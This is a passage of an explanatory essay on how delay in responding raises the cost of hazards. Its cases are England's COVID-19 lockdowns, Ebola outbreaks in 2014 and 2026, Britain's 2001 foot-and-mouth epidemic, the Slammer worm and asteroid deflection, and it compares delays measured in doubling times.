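The simplest way for a government to avoid a rebound is to keep its measures in place. *Evaluating the Impact of Epidemic Control via State-Dependent Markovian Switching Modeling* (2026) simulated small outbreaks in which strict measures, once imposed, are never relaxed. Imposing them sooner reduced the average outbreak from 34 infections to 22 and ended it about ten days earlier. If measures are never relaxed, there is no rebound and the share-avoided formula applies.

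The second condition is that the country can eliminate the virus. In the equations that both studies use, the number of infectious people shrinks but never reaches zero, so some infections always remain to start a rebound. In a real outbreak, the last infected person may recover without infecting anyone. Vietnam, Taiwan and New Zealand all aimed to eliminate the virus and then stop new arrivals from starting outbreaks, and Morris and colleagues count them as successes. Starting early makes elimination much quicker. If daily infections halve every 14 days, they take about 13 weeks to fall from 100 to one, and about 27 weeks to fall from 10,000. However, an attempt that falls short can end in a large resurgence. *Interplay between evolutionary and epidemic time scales challenges the outcome of control* (2026) simulated viruses that become more infectious as they evolve, and found that longer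 measures could shrink the first wave but leave a few infections that later caused one.

Postponing infections can be enough to save lives if a vaccine arrives in time. In December 2020 the UK became the first country to approve a COVID-19 vaccine, and people who had avoided infection until they were vaccinated faced a much less dangerous disease. When the Delta variant emerged in spring 2021, all four UK governments delayed their planned relaxations of restrictions so that more people could be vaccinated first. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry treats this as a lesson learned from the earlier lockdowns. Nobody could be sure in March 2020 that a vaccine would arrive in time, because vaccines usually take years to develop.

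Postponing infections had some value even without a vaccine. Knock and colleagues estimate that 1.00% of infections in England were fatal at the start of the first wave and 0.79% by the end, probably because doctors had learned how to treat the disease and hospitals were less crowded. If everyone spared infection by an earlier lockdown had caught the virus a few months later, about 18,000 of them would have died instead of 23,000. The earlier lockdown would then have saved about 5,000 lives, unless the rebound had got out of control and infected more people.

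Knock and colleagues warn that starting England's first lockdown a week earlier could have led to a larger second wave. They estimate that R was 0.88 during the second lockdown, in November 2020, and would have been 1.05 without immunity from the first wave. An earlier first lockdown would have roughly halved the first wave, leaving much less of that immunity. If the reduction in R were proportional to the size of the first wave, R in November would have been about 0.97, and infections would hardly have fallen. England would then have needed a stricter or earlier second lockdown.

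Knock and colleagues say the government could have avoided the larger second wave by bringing its autumn measures forward. But it is doubtful that ministers would have. The Inquiry found that none of the four governments had an exit strategy when they locked down, and that England's autumn restrictions were weak and late even though scientists had predicted a second wave from early in the pandemic. BBC News notes that the Inquiry does not claim an earlier first lockdown would have reduced the total death toll, which had reached 227,000 in the UK by 2023. The saving of 23,000 lives in the first wave could have lasted only if the government had also handled the autumn better.

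### The price of the measures

In the argument so far, the cost of restrictions limits how long they can last. Hondou (2020), in *Economic irreversibility in pandemic control processes*, instead treats that cost as something to minimise, and argues that delay makes the measures themselves more expensive.

Suppose R is 2 without measures. One government immediately holds R at 1 for 90 days. Another does nothing for 30 days and then has to hold R at 0.5 for 60 days to return infections to their original level. Each extra reduction in R is harder than the last, because easier measures such as handwashing come before harder ones such as closing factories. If the daily cost is proportional to the square of the reduction, the first government's measures cost 1 unit a day, or 90 units in total, and the second's cost 2.25 units a day, or 135 in total. The second government also has more infections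 over the 90 days.

Hondou proves that the delayed response costs more for any cost curve of this kind. If cost instead rose in a straight line, as Britton and Leskelä assume, each government's total would be 90 units, and the only benefit of acting early would be fewer infections. Hondou's assumption is more realistic because measures overlap.

But his proof covers only the growth phase of an epidemic, with no vaccine, seasons or build-up of immunity. In it, a government that acts early also has to keep its measures going for as long as the threat lasts. He shows that a country that will have to control infections anyway should do so while they are few. He leaves open whether it should control them at all, or try to eliminate them.

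In simulations with a fixed calendar of restrictions, acting earlier can cost more. In *From Urban Mobility to Epidemic Dynamics* (2026), an early lockdown controls the first wave best but loses more everyday activity, while a short lockdown preserves the most activity and allows slightly more infections. This is compatible with Hondou's result, which compares two governments that end with the same number of infections. A government can save money on restrictions by stopping early and accepting more disease.

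The most awkward case is an early response to a threat that would have come to nothing, because everyone bears the burden of the measures and nobody benefits. The COBR minutes of 12 March mention loneliness among isolated people, trouble getting care, and hospital staff staying at home to look after children when schools close. The Inquiry later found that the lockdowns delayed treatment for other illnesses, disrupted childhood and worsened inequality. Its chair said that ministers had not examined the harm to vulnerable people and schoolchildren seriously enough. According to the BBC, the advisers had no formal way to weigh such harms against infections.

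Suppose that waiting a week would show whether an outbreak is real, and that a real outbreak would grow fourfold in that week. If the outbreak is real, acting now leaves a loss of L and waiting leaves a loss of 4L, which is 3L more. If it is not real, acting now causes a loss of K from a week of unnecessary restrictions. Acting now is therefore better when the probability of a real outbreak is above K / (K + 3L).

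The threshold is 25% if the loss from a wasted week equals the whole loss from a prompt response, and about 3% if it is a tenth as large. The calculation ignores losses from restrictions when the outbreak is real, on the assumption that restrictions would be needed anyway and that waiting makes them last longer. It also assumes that a week is long enough to learn whether the outbreak is real, but it usually takes longer because infections take time to show up in the figures. A longer wait lowers the threshold if the total loss from restrictions in the meantime stays the same, and raises it if that loss grows faster than the outbreak.

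### Success that looks like overreaction

Governments that act early also have trouble showing afterwards that they were right. In March 2020 Anthony Fauci, who headed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, told a reporter, "If it looks like you're overreacting, you're probably doing the right thing." In *If it works we didn’t need it*, Kominsky, Reardon and Bonawitz (2021) tested whether people see successful precautions as overreactions.

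Their American participants read about two invented towns. In one, engineers displaced half the population to repair a dam that might fail. In the other, a power company cut off electricity during the hottest weeks to prevent wildfires. Before and after learning what happened, participants rated each precaution from 0 ("didn't do enough") through 50 ("appropriate response") to 100 ("complete overreaction").

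Before they knew the outcome, participants on average thought every precaution excessive, even when the risk was high. In the first experiment, the dam repairs scored 55.5 when the risk was high and 76.2 when it was low. In the second experiment, once participants knew the outcome, they judged precautions appropriate or too small on average only if the disaster had happened (42.0, compared with 56.9 if it had not).

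The paper's title slightly overstates this result. Participants in the second experiment already thought the precautions were excessive before they knew the outcome, giving average scores of 58.4 for high risks and 71.1 for low ones. A successful outcome made the precautions look somewhat less excessive, but it did not change people's minds enough.

In the first experiment, participants rated a precaution as less of an overreaction when they read that it had directly prevented the disaster, although successful precautions still scored above 50 on average. In the third, participants who learned that nothing bad would have happened anyway moved their ratings 4.8 points towards overreaction. It made no detectable difference whether the reason was mild weather or the sea god Poseidon holding up the dam.

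Kominsky and colleagues found modest effects, using invented situations and a scale they designed themselves. They also excluded many participants for failing comprehension checks, including nearly half of those in the second experiment. Some of the doubt is reasonable, because if the risk was low and nothing happened, the precaution may well have been unnecessary. The experiments had no objective standard for deciding whether it was.

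The same researchers then surveyed 450 US residents in January 2021 about real COVID-19 measures. *When you do it right it looks like you’re overreacting* (2021), their essay for the Social Science Research Council, reports that people who thought the pandemic had been less severe were more likely to see the measures as overreactions, and those who saw them that way were more likely to admit breaking the rules. The survey cannot show which caused which, since someone who dislikes wearing a mask may decide afterwards that the rule was excessive.

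A government that acts early keeps infections low, and many people conclude that the danger was exaggerated. If that judgement reduces compliance, a rebound becomes more dangerous, because most people are still susceptible and fewer may accept a second round of restrictions. Kominsky and colleagues recommend that officials explain exactly how a measure prevents harm, but they have not tested this strategy outside the laboratory.

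## The cost of delay in Ebola, foot-and-mouth disease and computer worms

The argument over England's first lockdown concerns a delay of seven days, in which infections probably doubled twice. Ebola doubled about every 20 days in West Africa in 2014, so the same delay there would have added only about 27% to the total. A computer worm that doubles in seconds would infect every machine it can reach long before seven days were up. Delays are therefore easier to compare across hazards when measured in doubling times rather than days.

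### Ebola in West Africa, 2014

Ebola spreads through the body fluids of people who are ill with it or have died of it, so home nursing and traditional burials can pass it on. *The geography of waiting* dates the death of the first West African patient to 28 December 2013. The World Health Organization received its first notification 85 days later, on 23 March 2014, and by 31 August it had counted 3,685 cases.

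*Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, a September 2014 paper by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), projected the epidemic's course in Liberia and Sierra Leone. Their spreadsheet model placed patients in treatment units, at home with precautions that included safe burial, or at home without effective isolation. In the model, patients in the first two settings infect fewer than one other person each on average. The researchers estimated that the epidemic would shrink and eventually end once about 70% of patients were in those two settings.

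In one simulation of the 2014 Ebola epidemic, a programme raised the share of patients in treatment units from 10% to 70% over 90 days. Daily cases peaked at 1,335 if the programme began on 23 September 2014 and at 4,178 if it began 30 days later. With a further 30 days' delay, daily cases reached 10,184 by 20 January 2015.

The researchers summarised this as a tripling for every 30 days of delay. The increases are 3.1-fold for the first 30 days and 2.4-fold for the second, and a 20-day doubling time would give 2.8-fold. The second month's delay would probably have done more harm than the 10,184 suggests, because that is the figure for the last day of the simulation, not a peak. Treatment units still held only 25% of patients that day, and cases were presumably still rising.

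At Ebola's growth rate in 2014, each day of delay made the epidemic about 3.5% larger, compared with about 22% for COVID-19 in England in March 2020. A month's delay against Ebola therefore enlarged the epidemic by about the same proportion as five days' delay against COVID-19.

### Why the worst projection did not come true

Without further action, the model projected about 550,000 cases in the two countries by 20 January 2015. Meltzer and colleagues thought that only about two in five cases were being reported, so they also gave a corrected figure of 1.4 million. The whole epidemic, including Guinea, ended with just over 28,000 reported cases and 11,000 deaths.

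The model had been fairly accurate over short periods. Its figures for 9 September in Liberia and 13 September in Sierra Leone, about two weeks after its last data, were within 9% of the reported totals. The January projection extended much further ahead. If the 8,000 cases projected for 30 September doubled every 15 days for 112 days, they would reach 1.4 million, before any correction for under-reporting. Doubling every 30 days would give about 106,000. The recorded growth rates in the two countries covered the whole range between these two doubling times.

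CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) explains that the September figures described what could happen if nobody did anything to slow the disease. Health agencies then built treatment units, handed out home-care kits and taught communities how to avoid infection, and people changed their behaviour. Meltzer and colleagues had written in September that their higher projections would become very unlikely as the planned measures took effect, and had suggested limiting such projections to about three months. It is therefore unfair to call the 1.4 million a failed forecast, but it is equally wrong to credit the response with the difference between that figure and 28,000.

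The treatment units can't explain the whole slowdown. *Temporal Changes in Ebola Transmission in Sierra Leone* estimated that R fell between August and December in all nine of the worst-hit districts, and was close to 1 by December. Most of those districts had too few beds during those months. Beds caught up with demand in early 2015 because transmission had already declined. *Successful Control of Ebola Virus Disease* reports that Kailahun, where Sierra Leone first detected Ebola in May 2014, had eliminated transmission by December, even though case numbers were high elsewhere.

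The tripling also assumes that families would have gone on nursing and burying their relatives in the same way while they waited for beds. That was reasonable for a month's delay in September, when cases were still doubling about every 20 days. By December, with R near 1, a month's delay would have had a much smaller effect. The tripling was a safer number to use than the 550,000, because it depends on growth over the next month rather than over nearly four months.

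### Two responses to the same virus in 2026

On 15 May 2026, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo both declared outbreaks of Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, a rare species with no approved vaccine or treatment.

Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues (2026) reconstructed Uganda's response in *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness*. An infected traveller crossed the border on 8 May. On 14 May a community leader alerted the head of the health service, and by 16 May officials had completed all seven early actions, including laboratory confirmation and infection control. Uganda had 20 confirmed cases, 15 of them in people infected in Congo, and its outbreak was over by 27 August.

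Genetic sequencing showed that Congo's 2026 Ebola outbreak began in February, so the official record understates how slow the response was. Akem and Oben (2026), in *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*, counted 20 days between the first documented symptoms, on 24 April, and the first laboratory detection. Bagalwa and Banchereau (2026), in *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*, report that doctors had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid, and that early tests looked for the more common Ebola virus.

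A CDC model puts the first human infection at about 19 February, 85 days before the declaration (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026, *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*). McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues (2026) assumed in *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus* that infections doubled every ten days. At that rate, infections would have doubled eight and a half times in those 85 days, growing about 360-fold. McCabe and colleagues estimated that between 280 and 2,520 people had caught the disease by 27 May. The ten-day doubling time is a rough figure based on early genetic data, and could have been seven or fourteen days.

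Mooring and colleagues found no sign that the virus was unusually infectious. They attributed the high risk of a very large outbreak mainly to how large it already was when it was discovered. In their simulations, 50 deaths by 24 May implied a start around 19 February, and 200 deaths implied a start three weeks earlier. If health workers then isolated 70% of patients, 6% of the simulated outbreaks with the later start reached 10,000 cases by 22 August, compared with 42% of those with the earlier start.

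Speed was only part of the reason for Uganda's success. Uganda also had an 84-bed treatment unit in its main hospital and staff with experience of earlier outbreaks, while Congo was fighting the disease amid rebel threats, strikes by unpaid health workers and mass displacement. *Delayed recognition of Ebola virus disease* (Matson, Chertow and Munster, 2020) found that outbreaks detected later tend to be longer and larger, but the effect of delay is hard to separate from other causes, because countries that are slow to notice an outbreak are often also less able to contain it. Late detection does not always lead to a large outbreak. Uganda detected its 2022 outbreak of another Ebola-type virus about six weeks late and still held it to 164 confirmed and probable cases.

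Later projections for Congo included both overestimates and underestimates. When Mooring and colleagues assumed that only 20% of patients were isolated, 65% of their simulations passed 20,000 cases by 22 August. The confirmed count that day was 5,514, according to ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026). The comparison is rough because the simulations left out changes in people's behaviour and the confirmed count misses some infections.

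Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues (2026) based the projections in *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* on slowing growth. The doubling time of reported Ebola cases had lengthened from under ten days in early June to about 29 days by mid-July. Their three scenarios gave between 2,435 and 10,839 cases by 14 January 2027. Cases had already reached 12,550 by 2 December 2026, with 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

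Between 22 August and 2 December, the epidemic was no longer growing exponentially. Confirmed cases rose by about 74 a day until 23 September and by about 67 a day after that. At that steady pace, each extra day before the outbreak comes under control adds roughly 67 confirmed cases and 34 deaths. In the spring, each day's delay added about 7% to all later cases and deaths.

### Foot-and-mouth disease in Britain, 2001

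Foot-and-mouth disease infects cattle, sheep and pigs. The British government banned livestock movements three days after the first confirmed case in 2001, but the disease kept spreading between nearby farms. On 27 March, 33 days after livestock markets closed, the government began a national culling policy. It aimed to slaughter the animals on an infected farm within 24 hours of a report, and those on neighbouring farms within 48 hours.

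*Disease Prevention versus Data Privacy*, which adapts one of the models from 2001, uses timings that show why fast slaughter matters. A farm incubates the disease for five days, spreads it for four days before anyone reports it, and loses its animals a day later. It is therefore infectious for five days, and each extra day before slaughter adds a fifth to that time. If an average farm infects 1.2 others when slaughter comes three days after the report, the epidemic grows. Cutting the wait to one day would lower that number to 0.86 and make the epidemic shrink, assuming farms spread the disease at a steady rate.

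A late lockdown is a single delay that multiplies the epidemic's total size, whereas delays in slaughtering infected herds recur on every affected farm and raise the reproduction number R. Slaughtering a day sooner on each farm can therefore determine whether the epidemic grows at all.

The same timings explain the cull of neighbouring farms. If an infected farm passes the disease to its neighbour as soon as it becomes infectious, the neighbour is four days into its own infection when the first farm is reported. Slaughtering the neighbour's animals 48 hours later removes them after one infectious day, three days before anyone would have noticed symptoms. Animals on neighbouring farms infected at least a day later would be slaughtered before they could spread the disease.

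*Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* gives totals of 2,026 infected farms and 8,570 others where the government culled animals pre-emptively, more than four for each infected farm. More than two million animals died, and the epidemic led to losses of about £6.5 billion.

Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009), in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, describe the culling of livestock on neighbouring farms as the most controversial part of the response. But in their simulations, a national policy of such culling reduced the total number of farms that lost livestock, including those culled under the policy. The study is not a fully independent check, because one of the researchers, Matt Keeling, had helped to build a model that informed the response in 2001.

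That model predicted regional patterns well but could not reliably predict which farms would be infected. According to *The performance of approximations of farm contiguity*, the model's simulations identified only about 12% of the farms that reported the disease, partly because chance plays a large role in which farms catch it. The modellers could therefore defend the cull as a national policy, but they could not tell a particular farmer that his animals would have fallen ill.

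Critics can also ask, as they do about lockdowns, whether the epidemic was already slowing. The 2001 epidemic's growth rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to the time since it began, so the epidemic grew as a power of time and had no fixed doubling time. If the number of infected farms rose with the cube of time, it would take about 5 days to double on day 20 and about 10 days on day 40. Extrapolating February's growth into April would therefore exaggerate the harm from a late cull. The early slowdown also means that the cull was not the only reason the epidemic ended, although simulations by Tildesley and colleagues suggest that it helped.

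### The Slammer worm, 2003

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft database software just before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 machines.

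Slammer was nearly a hundred times faster than an earlier worm, Code Red, because it did not wait for replies. Each infected machine sent out copies as fast as its processor and network connection allowed. Growing from one infected machine to 75,000 requires about 16 doublings, which would take two minutes and eighteen seconds at 8.5 seconds each. Slammer took longer because growth slows once most of the vulnerable machines are infected.

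During the exponential phase, one second of delay raised the number of infected machines by about 8.5%, and one minute raised it about 130-fold. After ten minutes, almost no vulnerable machines were left to protect. An engineer who started work at 06:00 would have prevented almost no infections, about the same as one who started at noon, but could have restored services sooner. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a later article by the same researchers, concludes that the worm spread too fast for any human response to be effective.

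Only a defence that was already in place or that worked automatically could have helped. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw six months earlier, so the delay that mattered was in installing it. That delay did no harm until 25 January, when the machines still without the fix became infected within minutes.

### Delay measured in doublings

Under the 7-1-7 target, which WHO helped develop, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days, notify the authorities within one more day, and complete its early response within another seven. Uganda met all three parts in 2026. Kayiwa and colleagues cite a review of 41 events in five countries, in which 54% met the detection target and 49% met the response target.

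If a country took the full 15 days that the target allows, Ebola cases would less than double at the rate seen in West Africa in 2014. COVID-19 cases, at their March 2020 rate, would double more than four times and grow nearly 20-fold. A country could therefore meet the target and still respond far too late to a fast-spreading disease.

The response times in the table measure different things, so they are only a rough guide to how well each response went. The English figure, for instance, covers the disputed week but not the earlier weeks of undetected spread. Foot-and-mouth disease is not in the table because it had no fixed doubling time.

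| Hazard | Doubling time | Response time | Doublings | Growth in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, Uganda, 2026 | About 10 days | 8 days, from the virus's arrival to the last early action | 0.8 | ×1.7 |
| COVID-19, England, March 2020 | About 3.5 days | 7 days, from distancing advice to lockdown | 2 | ×4 |
| Ebola, West Africa, 2013–14 | About 20 days | 85 days, from the first known death to WHO's notification | 4.3 | ×19 |
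| Ebola, Congo, 2026 | About 10 days | 85 days, from the estimated first infection to the declaration | 8.5 | ×360 |
| Slammer worm, 2003 | 8.5 seconds | 10 minutes, for a very quick human reaction | 71 | ×75,000, the limit, after about 16 doublings |

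## Asteroid impacts and other hazards with a fixed date

Viruses and computer worms multiply while people wait, but the force and date of an asteroid impact stay the same. Delay still makes the response harder, because the push needed to make the asteroid miss grows as the date gets closer.

### The push needed for a miss

The Earth moves a distance equal to its own radius in about three and a half minutes, so an asteroid that would have hit it can miss by arriving a few minutes early or late. A spacecraft can shift the arrival time this much if, years ahead, it makes a very small change in the asteroid's speed, called delta-v (Δv).

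Suppose a spacecraft speeds up an asteroid on a nearly circular orbit by 1%. The orbit becomes about 2% wider, and each trip around the Sun takes about 3% longer. Speeding an asteroid up therefore makes it late, and slowing it down makes it early. The error builds up with every orbit, so after a time t the asteroid is out of place by:

shift ≈ 3 × Δv × t

The table uses this formula to find the push that shifts an asteroid by one Earth radius, 6,371 km.

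| Time left | Push needed | Increase from one more day's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.34 cm/s | 0.014% |
| 10 years | 0.67 cm/s | 0.03% |
| 5 years | 1.3 cm/s | 0.05% |
| 1 year | 6.7 cm/s | 0.3% |

The push needed to deflect an asteroid doubles each time the time left before impact halves. With ten years left, the first doubling takes five years and the next takes two and a half. The doubling time is always half the time left, whereas an epidemic's doubling time stays the same during exponential growth. A day's delay with ten years left increases the push needed by 0.03%, while COVID-19 infections in England were growing by about 22% a day in March 2020.

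In a report for NASA, *Near Earth asteroid orbit perturbation and fragmentation*, Ahrens and Harris (1992) concluded that practical deflection requires a spacecraft to reach the asteroid years to decades before the impact. They estimated that asteroids 0.1, 1 and 10 km across would need nuclear explosions of a few kilotons, a few megatons and a few gigatons. Each tenfold increase in width multiplies both the asteroid's mass and the explosion by a thousand. That fits the formula, in which the change in speed needed depends on the time left and not on the asteroid's mass.

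In a *Nature* paper the same year, *Deflection and fragmentation of near-Earth asteroids*, they judged that a mass launched by rocket could divert an object about 100 metres across by hitting it. NASA tried this in September 2022 with its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART). The spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos, and slowed it by about 2.7 millimetres a second. Astronomers could measure only the change along the direction of travel, which is the part the formula uses (*Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos*, 2023). A lone asteroid slowed by the same amount would take about 25 years to shift by one Earth radius.

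The crash also changed the pair's path around the Sun, though by much less, largely because Didymos is so much heavier. *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection* (2026) gives the change in speed as 11.7 micrometres a second, which would move the pair by about 11 km in ten years. By the same reasoning, their 770-day orbit should have changed by about a tenth of a second. NASA reports a change of a fraction of a second.

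DART's push was larger than the spacecraft's own momentum because the crash threw out debris and the asteroid recoiled. Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, estimate that the total push was 2.13 ± 0.19 times the spacecraft's momentum. By the formula, doubling the push halves the warning time needed, so a spacecraft that could only just deflect an asteroid ten years ahead without recoil could do it five years ahead with recoil. Planners can't count on the same factor for other asteroids, though. In the reconstruction by Song and colleagues, 4% of the ejected mass supplied 71% of the extra push, so a modest difference in how the debris flies out could change the push a lot.

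### Where the formula fails

The factor of 3 applies to nearly circular orbits, but many asteroids have long, narrow ones. Remy (2019), in *The Effect of Warning Time on the Deflection of Earth-Impacting Asteroids*, describes simulations that calculated the push each of 10,000 impacting asteroids would need to miss the Earth by 4,000 miles, about one Earth radius. Lu (2019), in *Understanding What it Takes to Divert Asteroids*, reports that some asteroids need a push ten times larger or smaller than is typical.

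An asteroid on an elongated orbit moves fastest at perihelion, its closest point to the Sun, and a push there changes the length of its orbit most. The asteroid 2024 YR4, about 60 metres wide, has such an orbit, and for a while it seemed that it might hit the Moon in December 2032. Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4* that changing its speed by 0.11 cm/s at its November 2028 perihelion would shift it by 1,314 km, enough to miss the Moon from the middle of the danger zone. The formula gives 0.34 cm/s for the same shift, so for this orbit its factor of 3 should be nearer 9.

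The push needed to deflect an asteroid rises and falls with each orbit instead of climbing smoothly. A spacecraft that could arrive a few months before perihelion may be more effective if it arrives a few months later.

Close to the impact, the formula is too optimistic, because the timing error no longer has whole orbits in which to build up. A 2021 exercise covered an invented asteroid that astronomers discover six months before it hits the Earth. Barbee, Benson and colleagues (2021), in *Space Mission Options for the 2021 PDC Hypothetical Asteroid Impact Scenario*, list the push it would need:

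| Time left | Formula | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 13 cm/s | 25.5 cm/s |
| 5 months | 16 cm/s | 28.2 cm/s |
| 4 months | 20 cm/s | 39.6 cm/s |
| 3 months | 27 cm/s | 65.9 cm/s |

Some of the gap comes from the Earth's gravity, which pulls in asteroids that would otherwise just miss. For 2024 YR4, gravity increases the Earth's effective radius as a target from 6,371 km to about 8,200 km. The gap also widens with time. Between four and three months before the impact, each day of waiting raises the push needed by about 1.7%, which is half the daily growth rate of Ebola in West Africa in 2014.

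Deflecting an asteroid 130 metres wide three months before impact would not be feasible, because engineers would have to launch about 294,000 kg of spacecraft two weeks after its discovery, on about 37 of NASA's largest planned rockets.

### Launch windows and other deadlines

Engineers can launch towards an asteroid only when it and the Earth are in suitable positions, and the gap between launch windows can be years. CNEOS, NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies, published the windows for a 2024 exercise about an invented asteroid that might hit the Earth on 12 July 2038. The table shows how many launches a deflection would take in a median case and in a difficult, 90th-percentile case. A kinetic impactor is a spacecraft that rams the asteroid, as DART did. An ion-beam spacecraft flies alongside the asteroid and pushes it gently with its exhaust for years.

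| Launch window | Method | Launches, median case | Launches, difficult case |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Ion beam | 3 | 18 |
| September 2027 | Kinetic impactor | 1–2 | 7 |
| July 2028 | Ion beam | 4 | More than 20 |
| May 2029 | Kinetic impactor | 1–2 | 8 |
| July 2029 | Ion beam | 11 | More than 20 |
| July 2032 | Kinetic impactor | 1–2 | 7 |
| July 2033 | Ion beam | More than 20 | More than 20 |
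| August 2034 | Kinetic impactor | 2 | 12 |

Delaying kinetic impactors from 2027 to 2032 does not change the number of launches needed. Delay matters much more for ion beams, because a spacecraft that arrives late has less time to push the asteroid and the effect has less time to build up. Waiting from July 2028 to July 2029 nearly triples the number of ion-beam launches needed. A day's delay in June 2026 might have no effect, or it might miss the launch window and postpone an ion-beam launch by two years.

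Barbee and colleagues write that an interplanetary spacecraft able to match speeds with its target typically takes at least five years to build. For 2024 YR4, every launch date that would let such a spacecraft deliver a nuclear device fell in late 2028. Work would have had to begin by late 2023, a year before astronomers discovered the asteroid.

A late push may also break the asteroid, leaving large pieces still on course. Barbee and colleagues use a rule of thumb that a push is safe up to a tenth of the asteroid's escape velocity, the speed at which loose rock would leave its surface for good. For their median estimate of 2024 YR4's mass, the limit is about 0.34 cm/s. On a nearly circular orbit, a push that small would have to come 20 years ahead to produce a miss of one Earth radius. The rule is rough. DART's push was well within the limit for Dimorphos, but Lea (2026), in *Hera spacecraft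 gets 1st up-close look at stadium-sized hole punched in asteroid*, reports that Hera's first close images show a crater across the asteroid's entire width.

When it is too late for a safe deflection, engineers can try to destroy the asteroid instead by changing its velocity by at least ten times its escape velocity. The aim is to leave fragments no wider than 10 metres, scattered widely enough that almost all miss. Barbee and colleagues wanted this done at least three months before the encounter so that the debris had time to disperse. The latest launch dates they found suitable for 2024 YR4 were in October 2031 for a nuclear device and April 2032 for an impactor.

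An impactor could have destroyed an asteroid up to 79 metres wide if launched in April 2030, or up to 81 metres wide if launched in April 2032. Waiting two years would therefore not have made the method less powerful, but there would have been no later launch to fall back on if it failed.

A gravitational keyhole, a narrow region of space near the Earth, can also set a deadline, because an asteroid that passes through it on one visit will hit the Earth on a later one. Suppose a flyby is ten years away and moving the asteroid by 1 km would keep it out of a keyhole. The formula gives a required change in speed of about one micrometre a second, less than a tenth of the change DART made to the Didymos pair. Once the asteroid has passed through the keyhole, engineers have to move it by thousands of kilometres, so a one-day delay that runs past the flyby could make the required push thousands of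 times larger.

Keyholes also make a deflection harder to aim. Early observations of 2024 YR4 suggested that two keyholes leading to an Earth impact in 2047 lay within 7,000 km of the path that would hit the Moon. Barbee and colleagues thought a deflection was extremely unlikely to push the asteroid into one, but a careful plan would still have had to avoid them.

Governments can miss the chance to act through indecision as well as slow engineering. In a 2019 exercise, impactor spacecraft accidentally broke a fictional asteroid apart. Barbee, Chodas and colleagues (2019) record in *2019 PDC Mitigation Mission Options* that governments had not settled a controversy over nuclear devices in time to send them, and that none of the original spacecraft was still working.

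Once the last workable launch date has passed, only civil defence can reduce the loss, and each day's delay leaves one day less for evacuation. The US National Academies list warning, shelter and evacuation as the main response to a threat of any size with very short warning, since nuclear explosions also require years to decades of notice. In the 2021 exercise, no country could have launched a spacecraft in time, so a nuclear mission was only hypothetical. The planners estimated that a reconnaissance flight, had one been possible, would have cut the largest plausible damage radius from about 470 km to 160 km, reducing the area to evacuate by a factor of about nine.

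### Waiting for better observations: 2024 YR4

The best argument for delay is that further observations may show the asteroid will miss. A telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and monitoring centres soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The odds passed 1% in late January 2025, and on 29 January the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first official notice of a potential impact. The odds peaked at about 3% on 18 February and dropped below 1% two days later. By 23 February, astronomers had ruled out an impact with the Earth.

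New observations caused both the rise and the fall. Early on, astronomers knew only that the asteroid would cross a certain stretch of space that day, and the odds of impact were roughly the share of that stretch that the Earth took up. Including the effect of its gravity, the Earth was a target about 16,400 km across, so odds of 1% correspond to a stretch of about 1.6 million km and odds of 3% to one of about 550,000 km. Each observation shortened the stretch, which raised the odds while the Earth was still inside it and lowered them once it was not. A harmless asteroid can therefore look more and more dangerous until shortly before astronomers rule out an impact.

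The odds of the asteroid hitting the Moon had meanwhile risen to about 4% by May 2025. By then it was too faint for telescopes on the ground, which would not see it again until 2028. Barbee and colleagues cite estimates that debris from a lunar impact could have raised the number of tiny meteoroids in low Earth orbit to 1,000 times the normal level for a few days, endangering astronauts and satellites.

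The James Webb Space Telescope detected asteroid 2024 YR4 on 18 and 26 February 2026. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, used these images to reduce the uncertainty in its 2032 position about 32-fold. They predict that it will pass 22,900 ± 800 km from the Moon's centre. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, confirms that it can't hit the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

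Barbee and colleagues had published three plans in September 2025. Two required engineers to start building spacecraft by the end of that year, before anyone knew whether the asteroid would hit the Moon. The third could wait for Webb's attempt. Each plan involved at least two spacecraft, and waiting showed that none was necessary. Barbee's team did argue that a reconnaissance flight even to a harmless asteroid would be worthwhile practice for a real emergency.

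Whether it was right to wait, given what people knew in 2025, depends on how much waiting would have lowered the chance of a successful mission. Suppose an impact has a 4% probability and would do 100 times as much damage as the spacecraft would cost. If a few months' wait will settle whether the asteroid is going to hit, starting at once is better only if waiting would lower the chance of success by more than 24 percentage points. With launch windows open until 2032, a six-month wait probably wouldn't have lowered it that much, though a wait that closed the last window would have. Decision-makers face the same choice early in an outbreak, but there the harm from waiting a week is large from the start.

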